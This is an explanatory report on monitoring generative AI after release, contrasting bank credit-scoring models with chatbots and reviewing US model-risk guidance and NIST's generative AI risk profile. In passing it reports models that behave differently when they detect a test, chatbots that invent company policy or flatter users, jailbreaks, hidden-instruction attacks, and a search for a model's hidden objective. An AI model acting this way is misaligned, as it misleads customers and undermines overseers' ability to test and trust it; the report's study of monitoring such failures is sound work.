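# Monitoring generative AI systems after release for failures that earlier AI risk management did not cover

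## What changes when a deployed AI system generates its output

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. Examples include ChatGPT and the assistants in many banks' apps. Generative systems reached the general public in large numbers only after late 2022. By then lenders had been using an older kind of AI, the predictive model, for decades, and credit scores date from the late 1950s. A predictive model takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a score, a class or a forecast.

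Both predictive and generative AI systems can go wrong after release, so organisations keep measuring them while people use them. The methods for this were developed around predictive models, and they mostly depend on somebody eventually learning the right answer and comparing the output with it. Generative systems often give answers that can't be checked this way. They can also fail in ways that a credit-scoring model hardly could, such as stating a falsehood in fluent prose, flattering a user or helping someone commit a crime.

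Responsibility for such a system is often split between the developer, who trains the model, and the deployer, who puts it to use in a product or organisation. One company can do both, but a bank, for example, often deploys a model that someone else developed.

### One missed payment, two systems

Suppose a bank customer who missed a card payment in the spring applies for a car loan, and the bank's software scores her application. She also asks the chatbot in the bank's app whether the missed payment will count against her. The missed payment is now an input to both systems.

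According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), a typical model has eight to fifteen inputs, such as the share of a credit limit that the borrower is using. The model builder divides each input into ranges and gives each range a number of points. The points come from a logistic regression, a statistical method that here relates the logarithm of the odds of repayment to the records of past borrowers. The builder then tests the formula on records that were not used to fit it. The missed payment puts the customer in a worse range on one input. The software adds up her points to get her score, so two people with identical records get identical scores.

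A credit score usually predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within the next 18 to 24 months, so the bank can check the prediction once that time has passed. Ground truth is the verified answer or actual outcome used to check an output. Once the bank has it, it can count how many borrowers in each score range fell behind. Fair Isaac, the company behind the widely used FICO score, told the Federal Reserve Board that about 40% of new accounts went bad among people scoring below 520, and fewer than 1% among people scoring 760 or more.

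Credit scores can still be inaccurate. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) compared a widely used score with their own machine-learning model on the credit files of a million US households. They found that the score put 41% of consumers in a risk category that did not match their actual chance of default. In an average quarter, the score ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter about 85% of the time, but that figure dropped notably during the 2007–2009 crisis. Such a drop is a typical symptom of drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct outputs, that can degrade performance. Albanesi and Vamossy could measure both failures because the credit files recorded who defaulted.

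The customer's question to the chatbot takes a different route. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the process for a common type of system as

r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q)

Here q is the question, D is a set of documents that a search has found for it, and i is the deployer's instructions. The sign ⊕ means joining these into one text, which the language model G turns into a response r. In the customer's case, the deployer might use i to tell the model to be polite, keep to banking and never promise a loan, while D might include the bank's page on eligibility. The model generates its response one fragment at a time, usually with some randomness in the choice of each fragment, so the same question can produce different responses.

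A woman who asks a generative AI system about a loan gets a paragraph of advice. If it quotes an interest rate, somebody can check the rate. But nothing that happens over the next two years will show whether the advice as a whole was right, whether it put her off applying for a loan she would have got, or whether the system should have detected that she was short of money.

### The parts of a generative system

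The formula also shows that several parties shape the reply. The customer supplies only q. The bank controls i and the collection that D comes from, and an outside supplier often controls G. Most products also add filters and tools. A change to any one of these alone can alter what customers read.

The instructions, often called the system prompt, are the easiest part of a deployed system to change. On 14 May 2025 someone altered the prompt of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. For a few hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes it doing so when a baseball podcast asked for a shortstop's statistics. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI called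 the change unauthorised and said it had bypassed the company's review process for prompts. Testing the model before release would not have caught this fault, because it did not yet exist.

Retrieval, the search that supplies D, gives the model current facts without retraining and reduces invented answers. It can also make the model's answers less safe. An and colleagues asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first alone and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without documents and 9.2% with them. Harmful documents explain only a little of the rise, since the rate was still 7.9% when the paragraphs were harmless. One model used a text about police tracking vehicles by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. The rate of unsafe answers changed markedly for eight of the eleven models, but hardly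 at all for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), a later experiment, narrows the finding. It tested five fairly small open models on documents chosen by the researchers rather than by a search engine. All five gave the most harmful replies when a document contained the harmful answer. When the documents shared the topic but lacked the answer, three models gave harmful replies at roughly their normal rate or below it, one stayed slightly above, and Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly higher. Random harmless documents made every model safer. Harmless material can therefore make a model less safe, but whether it does depends on the model, so a deployer has to test its own combination of model and documents. Neither experiment covers ordinary banking questions or the strongest models of late 2026.

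Filters check what goes into the model or comes out of it. Many are classifiers, models that sort inputs or outputs into categories such as harmful and harmless. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, estimates the probability that a text breaks each of four policies. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used ShieldGemma as one of three judges. They had it flag a reply if any of the four probabilities passed 0.5, and they counted a reply as unsafe if at least two judges flagged it. A bank that lowered such a threshold to 0.3 would block more abuse, but probably also more messages from customers describing a scam they had fallen for.

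Tools let the model look things up or act. Lloyds, a British bank, has announced an assistant that turns a customer's question into code that queries her transactions, according to National Technology News' *Lloyds brings agentic AI to mobile app in 'UK first'*. The assistant also has a memory, so earlier conversations can affect later ones. Mistakes that models already made can have new consequences when they use tools. For example, if the model misreads a question, the customer may now get a precise but wrong figure for her spending.

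A deployed generative AI system runs on a foundation model, a broadly trained model that many different products use. EMARKETER's *Starling Bank launches a Gemini-powered virtual assistant* reports that the assistant at Starling, another British bank, runs on Google's Gemini. Lenders typically re-estimate a credit score every couple of years, whereas AI suppliers release new models every few months. When a supplier updates or retires a model, every product that runs on it may behave differently, even though the deployer has changed nothing.

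Faults are hard to trace in a system that combines a model with retrieval and tools. If the system gives a wrong answer about loan eligibility, the search may have missed the right page, or the model may have ignored it. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that a deployer can tell which happened only by measuring retrieval and generation separately. They add that when a system uses tools, a correct final answer can hide an unsafe step taken to reach it.

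### Why the outputs are hard to check

A credit model takes the same eight to fifteen inputs every time, and software can flag a missing or impossible value. Customers can type anything into a bank's chatbot. They paste in letters from debt collectors, switch languages halfway through and ask three things at once. Some will ask for a cover letter or help with a divorce, which the bank didn't plan for and test sets are unlikely to include.

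A generative system can give many different acceptable answers to the same question, and a bad answer can look just like a good one. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes customer chatbots that fill gaps in their information by inventing what sounds like company policy, and courts that hold the company responsible. Such confidently stated false content is usually called hallucination, or technically confabulation, and it triggers no error message. Naveed and colleagues note that predictive models can also fail silently, since any learned system can stay online and return valid-looking output while its quality falls. But a bank that uses a predictive model to approve loans will eventually count its defaults, whereas a customer who believed an invented rule may never find out it was false.

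Variation between replies also makes monitoring harder. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) reports a University of Georgia study that found AI chatbots gave inconsistent financial advice. One good reply to a test question is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good, and a reviewer who cannot reproduce the reply a customer complained about has not shown that the complaint was mistaken.

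Some users attack the system by rewording a forbidden request until a version gets through, which is known as jailbreaking. Loan applicants may likewise try to game a credit score. Whether a jailbreak works depends on the whole system. An and colleagues found that prompts which broke a model's safeguards when it worked alone failed once retrieval was on, so a list of known attacks against the bare model is a poor guide to how the product will respond. Other users confide in the system, which nobody does with a credit score. They ask it whether to leave a job or a spouse, they come back every night, and some of them are children or in crisis.

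### Monitoring, and why testing first cannot replace it

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards, published a working definition of post-deployment monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines "post-deployment" as the period after an AI system enters "at least partial working operation", and monitoring as any type of measurement in that period, whether continuous or occasional. The definition covers the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, but not wider questions such as the effect of AI on employment. It includes both one-off studies of real users and filters that check every message.

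Rao and colleagues regard testing before release as valuable but limited. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the range of ways people use a live product. Outputs vary even when the input stays the same. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

The volume of use is another reason to monitor AI systems after release. The British bank NatWest counted 12.9 million retail conversations with its assistant Cora in 2025, according to NatWest Group's *Succeeding with customers through tech, data and AI*. Only some of them involved generative AI, but the total gives a sense of scale. At that volume, a fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000 would occur about 1,290 times a year, yet a test of 1,000 conversations would have roughly a 90% chance of missing it. By the end of that year, the bank had also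 increased the number of customer tasks that use generative AI from four to 21, so even a perfect test of the original four would not have covered most of them.

### The signals available

Once a system is live, a developer or deployer can draw on seven main sources of evidence.

- Logs record what users typed, what the system replied and which tools it called. They cannot show what the user did next, and privacy law may limit who can read them.
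- User ratings bring in the judgement of the person who had the problem, but most people ignore the request and Rao and colleagues heard from practitioners that the unhappy are likelier to answer. A customer who enjoyed a false answer may well rate it highly.
- Human reviewers who read a sample of conversations can catch faults that nobody thought to look for, though they see a tiny share of the traffic and will usually miss anything rare.
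- Classifiers can scan every message for a known kind of harm, but they work best on the kind of text they learned from. An and colleagues added a second judge when they checked documents, because their classifier had trained mainly on chatbot responses.
- Model graders, language models that judge another model's outputs (also called LLM-as-a-judge), can apply a written standard to thousands of open-ended replies, and can make mistakes of their own in doing so. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's experiment a grader agreed with human annotators on 95–96% of a 100-answer sample, but it had a reference answer to compare with, and a live conversation seldom comes with one.
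- Outside audits can find what a company has missed or would rather not report, within the limits of the access it grants. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to the training data failed.
- Incident reports describe events in which an AI system's use or malfunction contributed to actual harm, so they show consequences that a log cannot. They arrive after the damage, they lean towards cases that made the news, and they tend to miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people.

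## How US banks monitor models, and why generative AI was left out in 2026

US banks have probably the most developed system for monitoring predictive models. They call it model risk management and use it for credit scores, fraud detection and calculating how much capital they need. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses it as a template for governing AI agents (generative systems that carry out tasks with some independence), on the grounds that no other account of a model's life cycle is as mature. But US regulators left generative AI out when they rewrote their guidance on model risk management in April 2026. Most of the checks a bank runs on its car-loan score fail on its chatbot, but much of the organisation around those checks would still work, so people disagree about whether the regulators were right.

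### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued the guidance in April 2011. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, traces it to banks' growing use of models, which new capital rules had encouraged. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, puts more weight on the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had trusted models that underestimated how many investments could lose value together, and too few people were in a position to challenge them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted the guidance in 2017, according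 to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

SR 11-7 was never formally binding, but banks had reason to treat it as more than advice. It referred repeatedly to "supervisory expectations", and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was legally a rule. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with looser guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. Sullivan & Cromwell sets out the main differences:

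| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates | The same, but only if it is complex; simple spreadsheet sums and purely rule-based software do not count |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Which banks | All sizes for the Federal Reserve and OCC; mainly those above $1 billion in assets for the FDIC | Mainly those above $30 billion |
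| Models from vendors | Get evidence from the vendor, validate independently, plan for disruption | Understand the model, monitor it and analyse its outcomes |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |
| Departing from the guidance | Consequences unclear | No supervisory criticism |

The last row applies to credit scores as much as to anything else, but it has limits. A footnote preserves the regulators' power to act against unsafe practices and legal violations, and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states only that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism.

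### Checking a default score

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* gives the full text of SR 26-2, in which the agencies describe how a bank checks, before and after release, whether a model performs as expected.

In a review of *conceptual soundness*, reviewers assess and document the model's design, including its assumptions, the judgements behind them, the choice of data and the developers' tests. For the car-loan score, they might ask why a missed payment lowers the score by 40 points and not 20, or whether the past borrowers in the data resemble the people who apply now. Validation generally comes before first use. If the bank can't wait, the agencies suggest restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

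*Ongoing monitoring* means evaluating how far the model still performs as expected, given that products, clients or market conditions may have changed. The agencies do not prescribe a statistic for this. A common choice in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the spread of scores among new borrowers with the spread in the population on which the developers built the model:

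PSI = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual ÷ expected)

The sum runs over score bands, and "actual" and "expected" are the shares of borrowers in each band. Suppose the bank expected 20% of borrowers to fall in the low band, 50% in the middle and 30% in the high band, but now finds 30%, 50% and 20%.

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 × ln(1.5) ≈ 0.041 |
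| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 × ln(1) = 0 |
| High | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 × ln(0.667) ≈ 0.041 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a band adds to the index whether its share has grown or shrunk. Here the index is about 0.08. Under the customary thresholds described in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial change. The bank would therefore raise no alert, even though the share in its riskiest band has grown by half.

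These thresholds are rules of thumb, and statisticians have criticised them for ignoring the number of bands and the number of people. If the bank compared 100 new borrowers with 100 old ones, chance alone would produce an index of 0.08 or more about one time in eight, by the usual chi-squared approximation. With 10,000 in each group, this would almost never happen by chance, so a large bank that waits for 0.1 may be ignoring a real change.

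The index uses only the scores, so the bank can calculate it as soon as it makes the loans, but it cannot show whether the predictions were right. Checking that requires *outcomes analysis*, which compares a model's outputs with "corresponding real-world outcomes". One form is the back-test. Suppose the bank has 10,000 new borrowers in the proportions above, and the score implied default rates of 10% in the low band, 4% in the middle and 1% in the high band. The bank therefore predicted 300, 200 and 20 defaults. Two years later, it counts 390, 210 and 22 actual defaults.

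The small excesses in the middle and high bands could easily be due to chance, but the 90 extra defaults in the low band are too many for that if borrowers default independently of one another, because the gap is more than five standard deviations. The score underestimates risk in the band that has grown. The bank might recalibrate the score, rebuild it or apply an overlay, which is an adjustment to the model's output. The test is still incomplete, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

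The agencies also want *effective challenge*, a critical analysis by objective experts throughout the model's life. This includes questioning how the developer interprets the monitoring results. For example, the developer might blame poor results on a short recession, which can push many borrowers into default at once, and might be right. The reviewers need enough expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it, and enough standing to get it fixed. Standing is perhaps the hardest to arrange in a bank that makes money from the model.

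### The same checks on the chatbot

The chatbot that told the customer about her missed payment barely fits the definition of a model in SR 26-2, which requires a model to process input data into "quantitative estimates". The chatbot calculates a probability for each fragment of text it might produce next, but it gives the customer a written paragraph. The 2011 definition allowed qualitative inputs, including expert judgement, but also required quantitative output, so the chatbot was an awkward case even before the agencies excluded it.

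A review of conceptual soundness can cover only part of a generative AI system. The bank can explain its instructions, its choice of documents and its filters, but usually not the training data or design of the foundation model, which belongs to somebody else. *Responsible Innovation* (2025) gives this limited visibility as a reason why traditional practice is hard to apply to language models. Where a theoretical review is impractical, the agencies accept other evidence, such as a comparison with other models. A bank could put the same thousand questions to two chatbots and learn which did better on them, but it would learn little about how either would answer different questions.

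Outcomes analysis fails more completely, because no later event shows whether the chatbot's advice was right. The bank can and should check the reply against its own lending rules, but somebody has to pick out the factual claims and look each one up.

*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) tried to extend SR 11-7 to generative systems. The problems it lists for outcomes analysis include factually incorrect output and output that is complete, relevant and correct but breaks the norms of acceptable language. The people who designed back-tests for models such as credit scores never had to check for the second problem, because a score contains no language.

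Some of a chatbot's tasks have outcomes that the bank can check. If the chatbot classifies a message as a report of a lost card and the customer then asks for the mortgage team, the bank learns that the classification was wrong. Ordinary classifier error rates work well enough for this kind of sorting, but they are much less useful for the chatbot's advice.

A bank could also adapt the population stability index (PSI) by sorting customers' questions into topics and comparing this month's mix with last year's. This would detect a surge in questions about a familiar product. But if a topic is new, the PSI is undefined, because the formula divides by the topic's expected share, which is zero. A worse problem is that the index covers only the questions. If the supplier replaced the model and customers kept asking about the same topics in the same proportions, the PSI would be zero even if the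 answers had changed.

### What carries over

The governance process around the checks transfers better than the checks themselves. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues that this process "transfers with high fidelity" to AI agents, and the claim is plausible for at least four parts of it.

The simplest is the inventory, a record of the models a bank is developing or using, with enough information to understand their risks. Banks need this at least as much for generative AI, since an employee can start using a chatbot on a work laptop without telling anyone. But the entries have to change. An ordinary entry states a model's inputs, outputs and purpose, and according to *Recursive Governance* (2026), an agent settles several such details only while it is running. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* would instead rank each agent by how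 independently it acts, how reversible its actions are and how far the damage could spread. It also assumes that agents built on the same foundation model will fail together, so having several of them would not make a bank safer. The agencies similarly advise banks to look at the combined risk from predictive models that share data and methods.

Independent challenge needs the least change to work for generative AI. A reviewer who did not build the chatbot can try to make it promise a loan, invent a fee waiver or reveal another customer's balance, and can take the results to a manager with the power to switch it off. This reviewer needs different skills from someone who checks a regression, but must be just as independent of the team that wants to launch.

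Change control, the practice of reviewing a model again when it changes, is harder to apply to generative AI. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) observes that the system built on SR 11-7 assumes, largely implicitly, that a validated model will produce stable outputs until the next review. *Recursive Governance* adds that agentic systems can break this assumption without anything happening that the bank would record as a change. A bank decides when to re-estimate the formula behind a credit score, but for a chatbot it would have to count every supplier update, edited instruction and new page in the document collection as a change, and rerun a fixed set of test questions after each. The US Food and Drug Administration faces the same difficulty with medical devices that run on another company's model.

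Vendor oversight matters more for chatbots than it did for scoring models. The agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but say the principles still apply. A bank should understand the vendor's design, development data and performance, then keep checking that the model is accurate and fit for its purpose. For a foundation model, the bank will often have to rely on these checks because it can't get the information it needs to understand the model. SR 11-7 also called for a contingency plan in case a vendor's product became unavailable. The 2026 text doesn't explicitly require one, which is odd because banks are now building products on models that suppliers replace every few months.

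### Footnote 3

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving." They give no other reason, and there is a wider dispute about how much of generative AI's risk is new. Other kinds of AI stay in scope. For the excluded models, each bank's own risk management and governance practices "should guide" its choice of controls.

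The exclusion depends on the technology, so it can apply even where the usual checks would work. Suppose a bank had a language model read loan applications and return a probability of default. The output would be a quantitative estimate, and in two years the bank could test it against real defaults. Every check that works on the car-loan score would work here, but on its face the footnote would still exclude the model. Banks may soon use generative AI for such decisions. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes an OCC report which expects that banks "may consider expanding" generative and agentic AI to "material financial decisions".

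Critics think the exclusion leaves a gap. American Banker's first opinion piece accepts that SR 11-7 did not suit language models and that banks needed relief from it, but argues that regulators removed the framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge their generative systems, and banks will have to guess what counts as a good answer. The piece's greater concern is agents. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner and an independent validator, but now several agents may work on one process, each using the previous one's output as its input, so an early mistake affects every later step.

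*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) likewise treats the exclusion as a sign that the main US framework for bank models does not reach the agents now entering consumer finance. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that some state attorneys general want Congress to regulate more, in contrast to the federal banking agencies.

The defenders' best argument is that generative AI changes too quickly for any fixed framework. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, calls the looser approach an honest response to this problem. A bank can validate a credit model in advance because it can understand beforehand how the model will behave, but it can't do this when the vendor keeps updating the model and employees keep finding new uses for it. The piece also argues that caution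 carries its own risk, because criminals can use new AI tools against a bank without waiting to validate them.

Generative AI is still subject to supervision despite the exclusion. Banks' general duties to manage risk still apply, as Sullivan & Cromwell stresses, and Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools they can use. The industry had wanted something somewhat different from the exclusion. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, wanted regulators to clarify how the existing principles on models and vendors applied to AI, with modest adjustments rather than an overhaul.

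Generative AI changes quickly, which is a good argument against requiring full validation before release but a weak one against the rest of the guidance. A fast-changing model needs more monitoring and independent challenge than a stable one, and a bank can still list a chatbot in its inventory. The agencies could have kept those parts for generative AI and dropped the others. Still, the critics probably overstate what banks lost, because SR 26-2 isn't binding even for credit scores. The main loss is a shared description of good practice, which banks need more for chatbots than for credit scores because a chatbot's mistakes are less likely to be noticed unless someone looks for them.

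### What regulators have done since

In April the three agencies also promised a request for information, a formal call for comments, "in the near future". It would cover model risk management, and in particular banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request imposes no new rules but helps regulators decide whether to act (The Daily Record, 2026).

The agencies do not appear to have issued the request. Neither the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, nor its *2026 News Releases* (2026), which runs to 4 December, contains one, and a joint request would normally appear in both. Its questions are therefore unknown, but the agencies' previous request on AI, in March 2021, offers a rough guide. It covered how institutions used AI, how they governed and controlled it, and what difficulties they had met, according to RegReport's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial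 institutions use AI for fraud prevention* (2021). Regulators have also been discussing AI directly with banks, both in writing and in conversation. Unnamed sources said in June 2026 that officials wanted to understand how banks used AI but were not yet prescribing anything, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

The OCC has meanwhile filled part of the gap on its own by publishing *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its examiners, on 4 November. The title is the current US administration's term for AI in general, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots. The OCC ranks risk by the consequences of failure, the system's independence and the degree of human oversight, and gives little weight to technical sophistication. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced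 model that only drafts internal documents. This approach avoids the oddity of footnote 3, where only the kind of technology matters.

The OCC's framework includes parts of model risk management as suggestions, which Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises. The OCC thinks some of the principles "may be instructive", with adjustments for systems whose outputs vary or whose suppliers keep updating them. It also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. A stability index or an overall error rate would easily miss the rare events. But the framework sets no enforceable standard, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

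State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have similar material. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the questions, documents and risk tiers that their umbrella group published in September for examiners to use if they wish. The same month, the federal agencies proposed new guidance on third-party risk, and in November they extended the comment period. For a bank whose chatbot runs on a supplier's model, that proposal could matter as much as anything the agencies eventually decide about AI.

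## The twelve generative AI risks in the NIST profile

The banking agencies left generative AI out of their April 2026 guidance, but US organisations already had a voluntary guide to its risks. NIST published that guide, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), in July 2024. The subtitle distinguishes it from the general framework that NIST released under the same name in January 2023.

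The 2023 framework divides AI risk management into four functions: *govern* (set policies and responsibilities), *map* (work out how people will use a system and what could go wrong), *measure* (test and track those risks), and *manage* (act on the results). A profile applies these functions to one setting or technology. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden instructed NIST to write one for generative AI.

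NIST does not appear to have revised the profile since. But on 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the 2023 framework for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (SI stands for super intelligence). The illustration with the announcement shows the same four functions. The profile takes its numbering from the 2023 framework, so it will probably need at least some editing once the new framework is final.

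### What NIST counted as a generative AI risk

The profile covers risks that are "unique to or exacerbated by" generative AI, but NIST never says which of the twelve are new and which are existing risks that generative AI made worse. The difference matters for monitoring because an organisation may already have the tools to find an old failure on a larger scale, and need only more of them, but have nothing that would detect a new one.

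NIST also limited itself to risks with some empirical evidence behind them in 2024, and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. It applied this rule loosely, because the first risk it lists is that AI will help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, though NIST summarized research on biological threats as finding that language models gave minimal help beyond what a search engine offered. Including the risk looks sensible in hindsight, since that finding applied to models far weaker than those of late 2026.

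Other omissions have become more serious over time. None of the twelve risks covers models that behave differently when they detect a test. Rao and colleagues treated this behavior in 2026 as a reason to monitor systems in use. The suggested actions mention autonomous agents only in a list of security threats.

The public working group that advised NIST also had a narrow brief, which covered governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and content provenance (records of where a piece of content came from and how it has changed, such as a watermark). Monitoring after release was not a separate topic, and this affected the actions NIST suggests for it.

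### The twelve risks

The table shortens NIST's definitions. The "new or old" column is the author's reading, not NIST's. "Old" means that people could cause or suffer much the same harm before generative AI, with or without a computer. Some signals in the last column follow from NIST's suggested actions, and the rest are inference.

| Risk | What can go wrong | New or old? | Possible signal after release |
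|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | People get information or design help for weapons of mass destruction more easily | Old, easier | Classifier alerts on weapons requests, which a specialist then reads |
| Confabulation | The system confidently states false content, strays from the request or contradicts itself | New in kind | Claims or citations that reviewers cannot match to any source |
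| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | The system produces threats, incitement or hateful material, or recommends self-harm or crime | Old, easier | Classifier alerts on messages and replies; user reports |
| Data privacy | The system leaks personal information or works it out from scattered facts | Mostly old; reciting training data is new | Scans of replies for personal details; complaints from the people concerned |
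| Environmental impacts | Training and running models uses resources and may harm ecosystems | Old, larger | Energy and water records |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | The system treats groups unequally, works worse in some languages or produces output that is too uniform | Old, larger | Different replies to requests that differ only in a name or dialect |
| Human-AI configuration | People trust the system too much or too little, treat it as human or become emotionally attached | Old, but conversation makes attachment easier | Drafts that employees accept unread; very long or frequent sessions |
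| Information integrity | People spread falsehoods cheaply, by accident or in organised campaigns | Old, cheaper | Many accounts asking for nearly identical posts |
| Information security | The system helps people attack computers, and attackers can target the system itself | Mostly old; hidden instructions to a model are new | Requests for malware; tool calls that the user did not ask for |
| Intellectual property | The system copies protected works or exposes trade secrets | Old, easier | Close matches to known works; takedown requests |
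| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | People make sexual images of children, or of adults who did not consent | Old, far easier | Image classifier alerts; reports from victims |
| Value chain and component integration | An organisation uses outside data, models or software without proper checks, and cannot trace faults to them | Old, harder to trace | Changed answers to fixed test questions after a supplier's update |

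Some of these judgments are debatable. In a hidden-instruction attack, for example, an attacker plants text in a document that the model will retrieve, and the model obeys it. A security engineer could object that this resembles an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form.

A harm that existed long before AI can still be new to the people who monitor AI. Propagandists have faked photographs for more than a century, but lenders never had to monitor their credit scoring models for fake images. Most of the risks in the table are therefore new to a bank's model risk team, although confabulation is the only one that is entirely new.

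In a footnote, NIST suggests that the risks can also be sorted into malfunctions, misuse by people, and effects on society, a grouping partly borrowed from a UK scientific report. This grouping is useful for monitoring because a malfunction can turn up in any conversation, a person misusing the system often tries to hide it, and some effects on society will not be visible in conversations at all. But NIST oddly puts human-AI configuration under misuse, even though a customer who trusts a chatbot too much or comes to depend on it emotionally has broken no rule. A search for rule-breakers would miss her. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest, has no entry of its own, and human-AI configuration is probably the closest.

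### Five actions for after release

NIST suggests more than 200 actions for these risks and gives each action a code. In MG-4.1-002, for example, MG stands for the manage function, 4.1 is a subcategory of the 2023 framework, and 002 marks the second action under that subcategory.

MG-4.1-002 is also the most direct instruction to monitor. In it, NIST tells organisations to establish, maintain and evaluate procedures for monitoring generative systems after release, particularly for confabulation, CBRN and cyber risks. These risks call for different searches. Confabulation can occur in any reply, so a large enough random sample will contain some. Requests for help with a weapon are so rare that a random sample will almost certainly contain none, so finding them requires searching all the traffic. NIST does not say whether the developer or the deployer should do this.

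Even for confabulation, whether monitoring works depends on details such as sample size. If 1% of the replies from a bank's chatbot contain an invented rule, a reviewer who reads 100 random replies a month has a 37% chance of finding no invented rules in a given month. To estimate that 1% rate to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence, the bank would need to read about 1,500 replies. NIST gives no sample size, tolerable error rate or interval between checks, so a bank that reads 20 replies a year and one that checks every message could both claim to have carried out the action.

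MG-4.1-004 recommends using active learning to find cases where the system fails or produces unexpected output. Active learning is a machine-learning method in which people label the examples that are most useful for training a model. Reviewers at the bank might label 500 replies as right or wrong and train a classifier on them. The classifier then scores new replies, the reviewers label those with the least certain scores, and the bank retrains the classifier on all the labeled replies.

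This finds borderline cases efficiently, but it can miss a falsehood that looks just like a good answer, because the classifier may give the reply a high score and never send it to a reviewer. The replies reviewers see are also a skewed selection, so the bank still needs a random sample to estimate how common errors are. NIST doesn't discuss these problems, or how to choose which replies people should label.

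Under MG-4.3-002, organisations record and track "reported errors, near-misses, and negative impacts", but the action does not define a near miss. An invented fee waiver that an employee notices before the customer relies on it would surely count. It is less clear whether the bank should count every false answer that a customer happened to ignore. Including them all could make the log enormous, but excluding them would leave out many of the chatbot's mistakes, and the log will already be limited to what somebody reports.

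NIST is more concrete about the contents of an incident report. It suggests fields such as the date, a description and the people affected (GV-4.3-002). It does not mention the version of the model or its instructions, which an investigator would need to reproduce the fault after an update. NIST separately suggests recording model versions in the organisation's inventory of AI systems (GV-1.6-003), so a bank could link its incident reports to that inventory.

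Under MG-2.4-004, organisations should set "specific criteria" for switching a system off and review them regularly, in line with how much risk they accept. NIST suggests no criteria. The bank might decide, for example, to withdraw the chatbot's loan answers if reviewers find more than three invented rules in 500 random replies. This rule would trigger a needless shutdown in about 2% of checks if the true rate is one in 500, and would catch the problem in about 99% of checks if the true rate is one in 50. Under MG-2.4-002, employees escalate incidents that meet the shutdown criteria, so vague criteria would leave them unsure when to do so.

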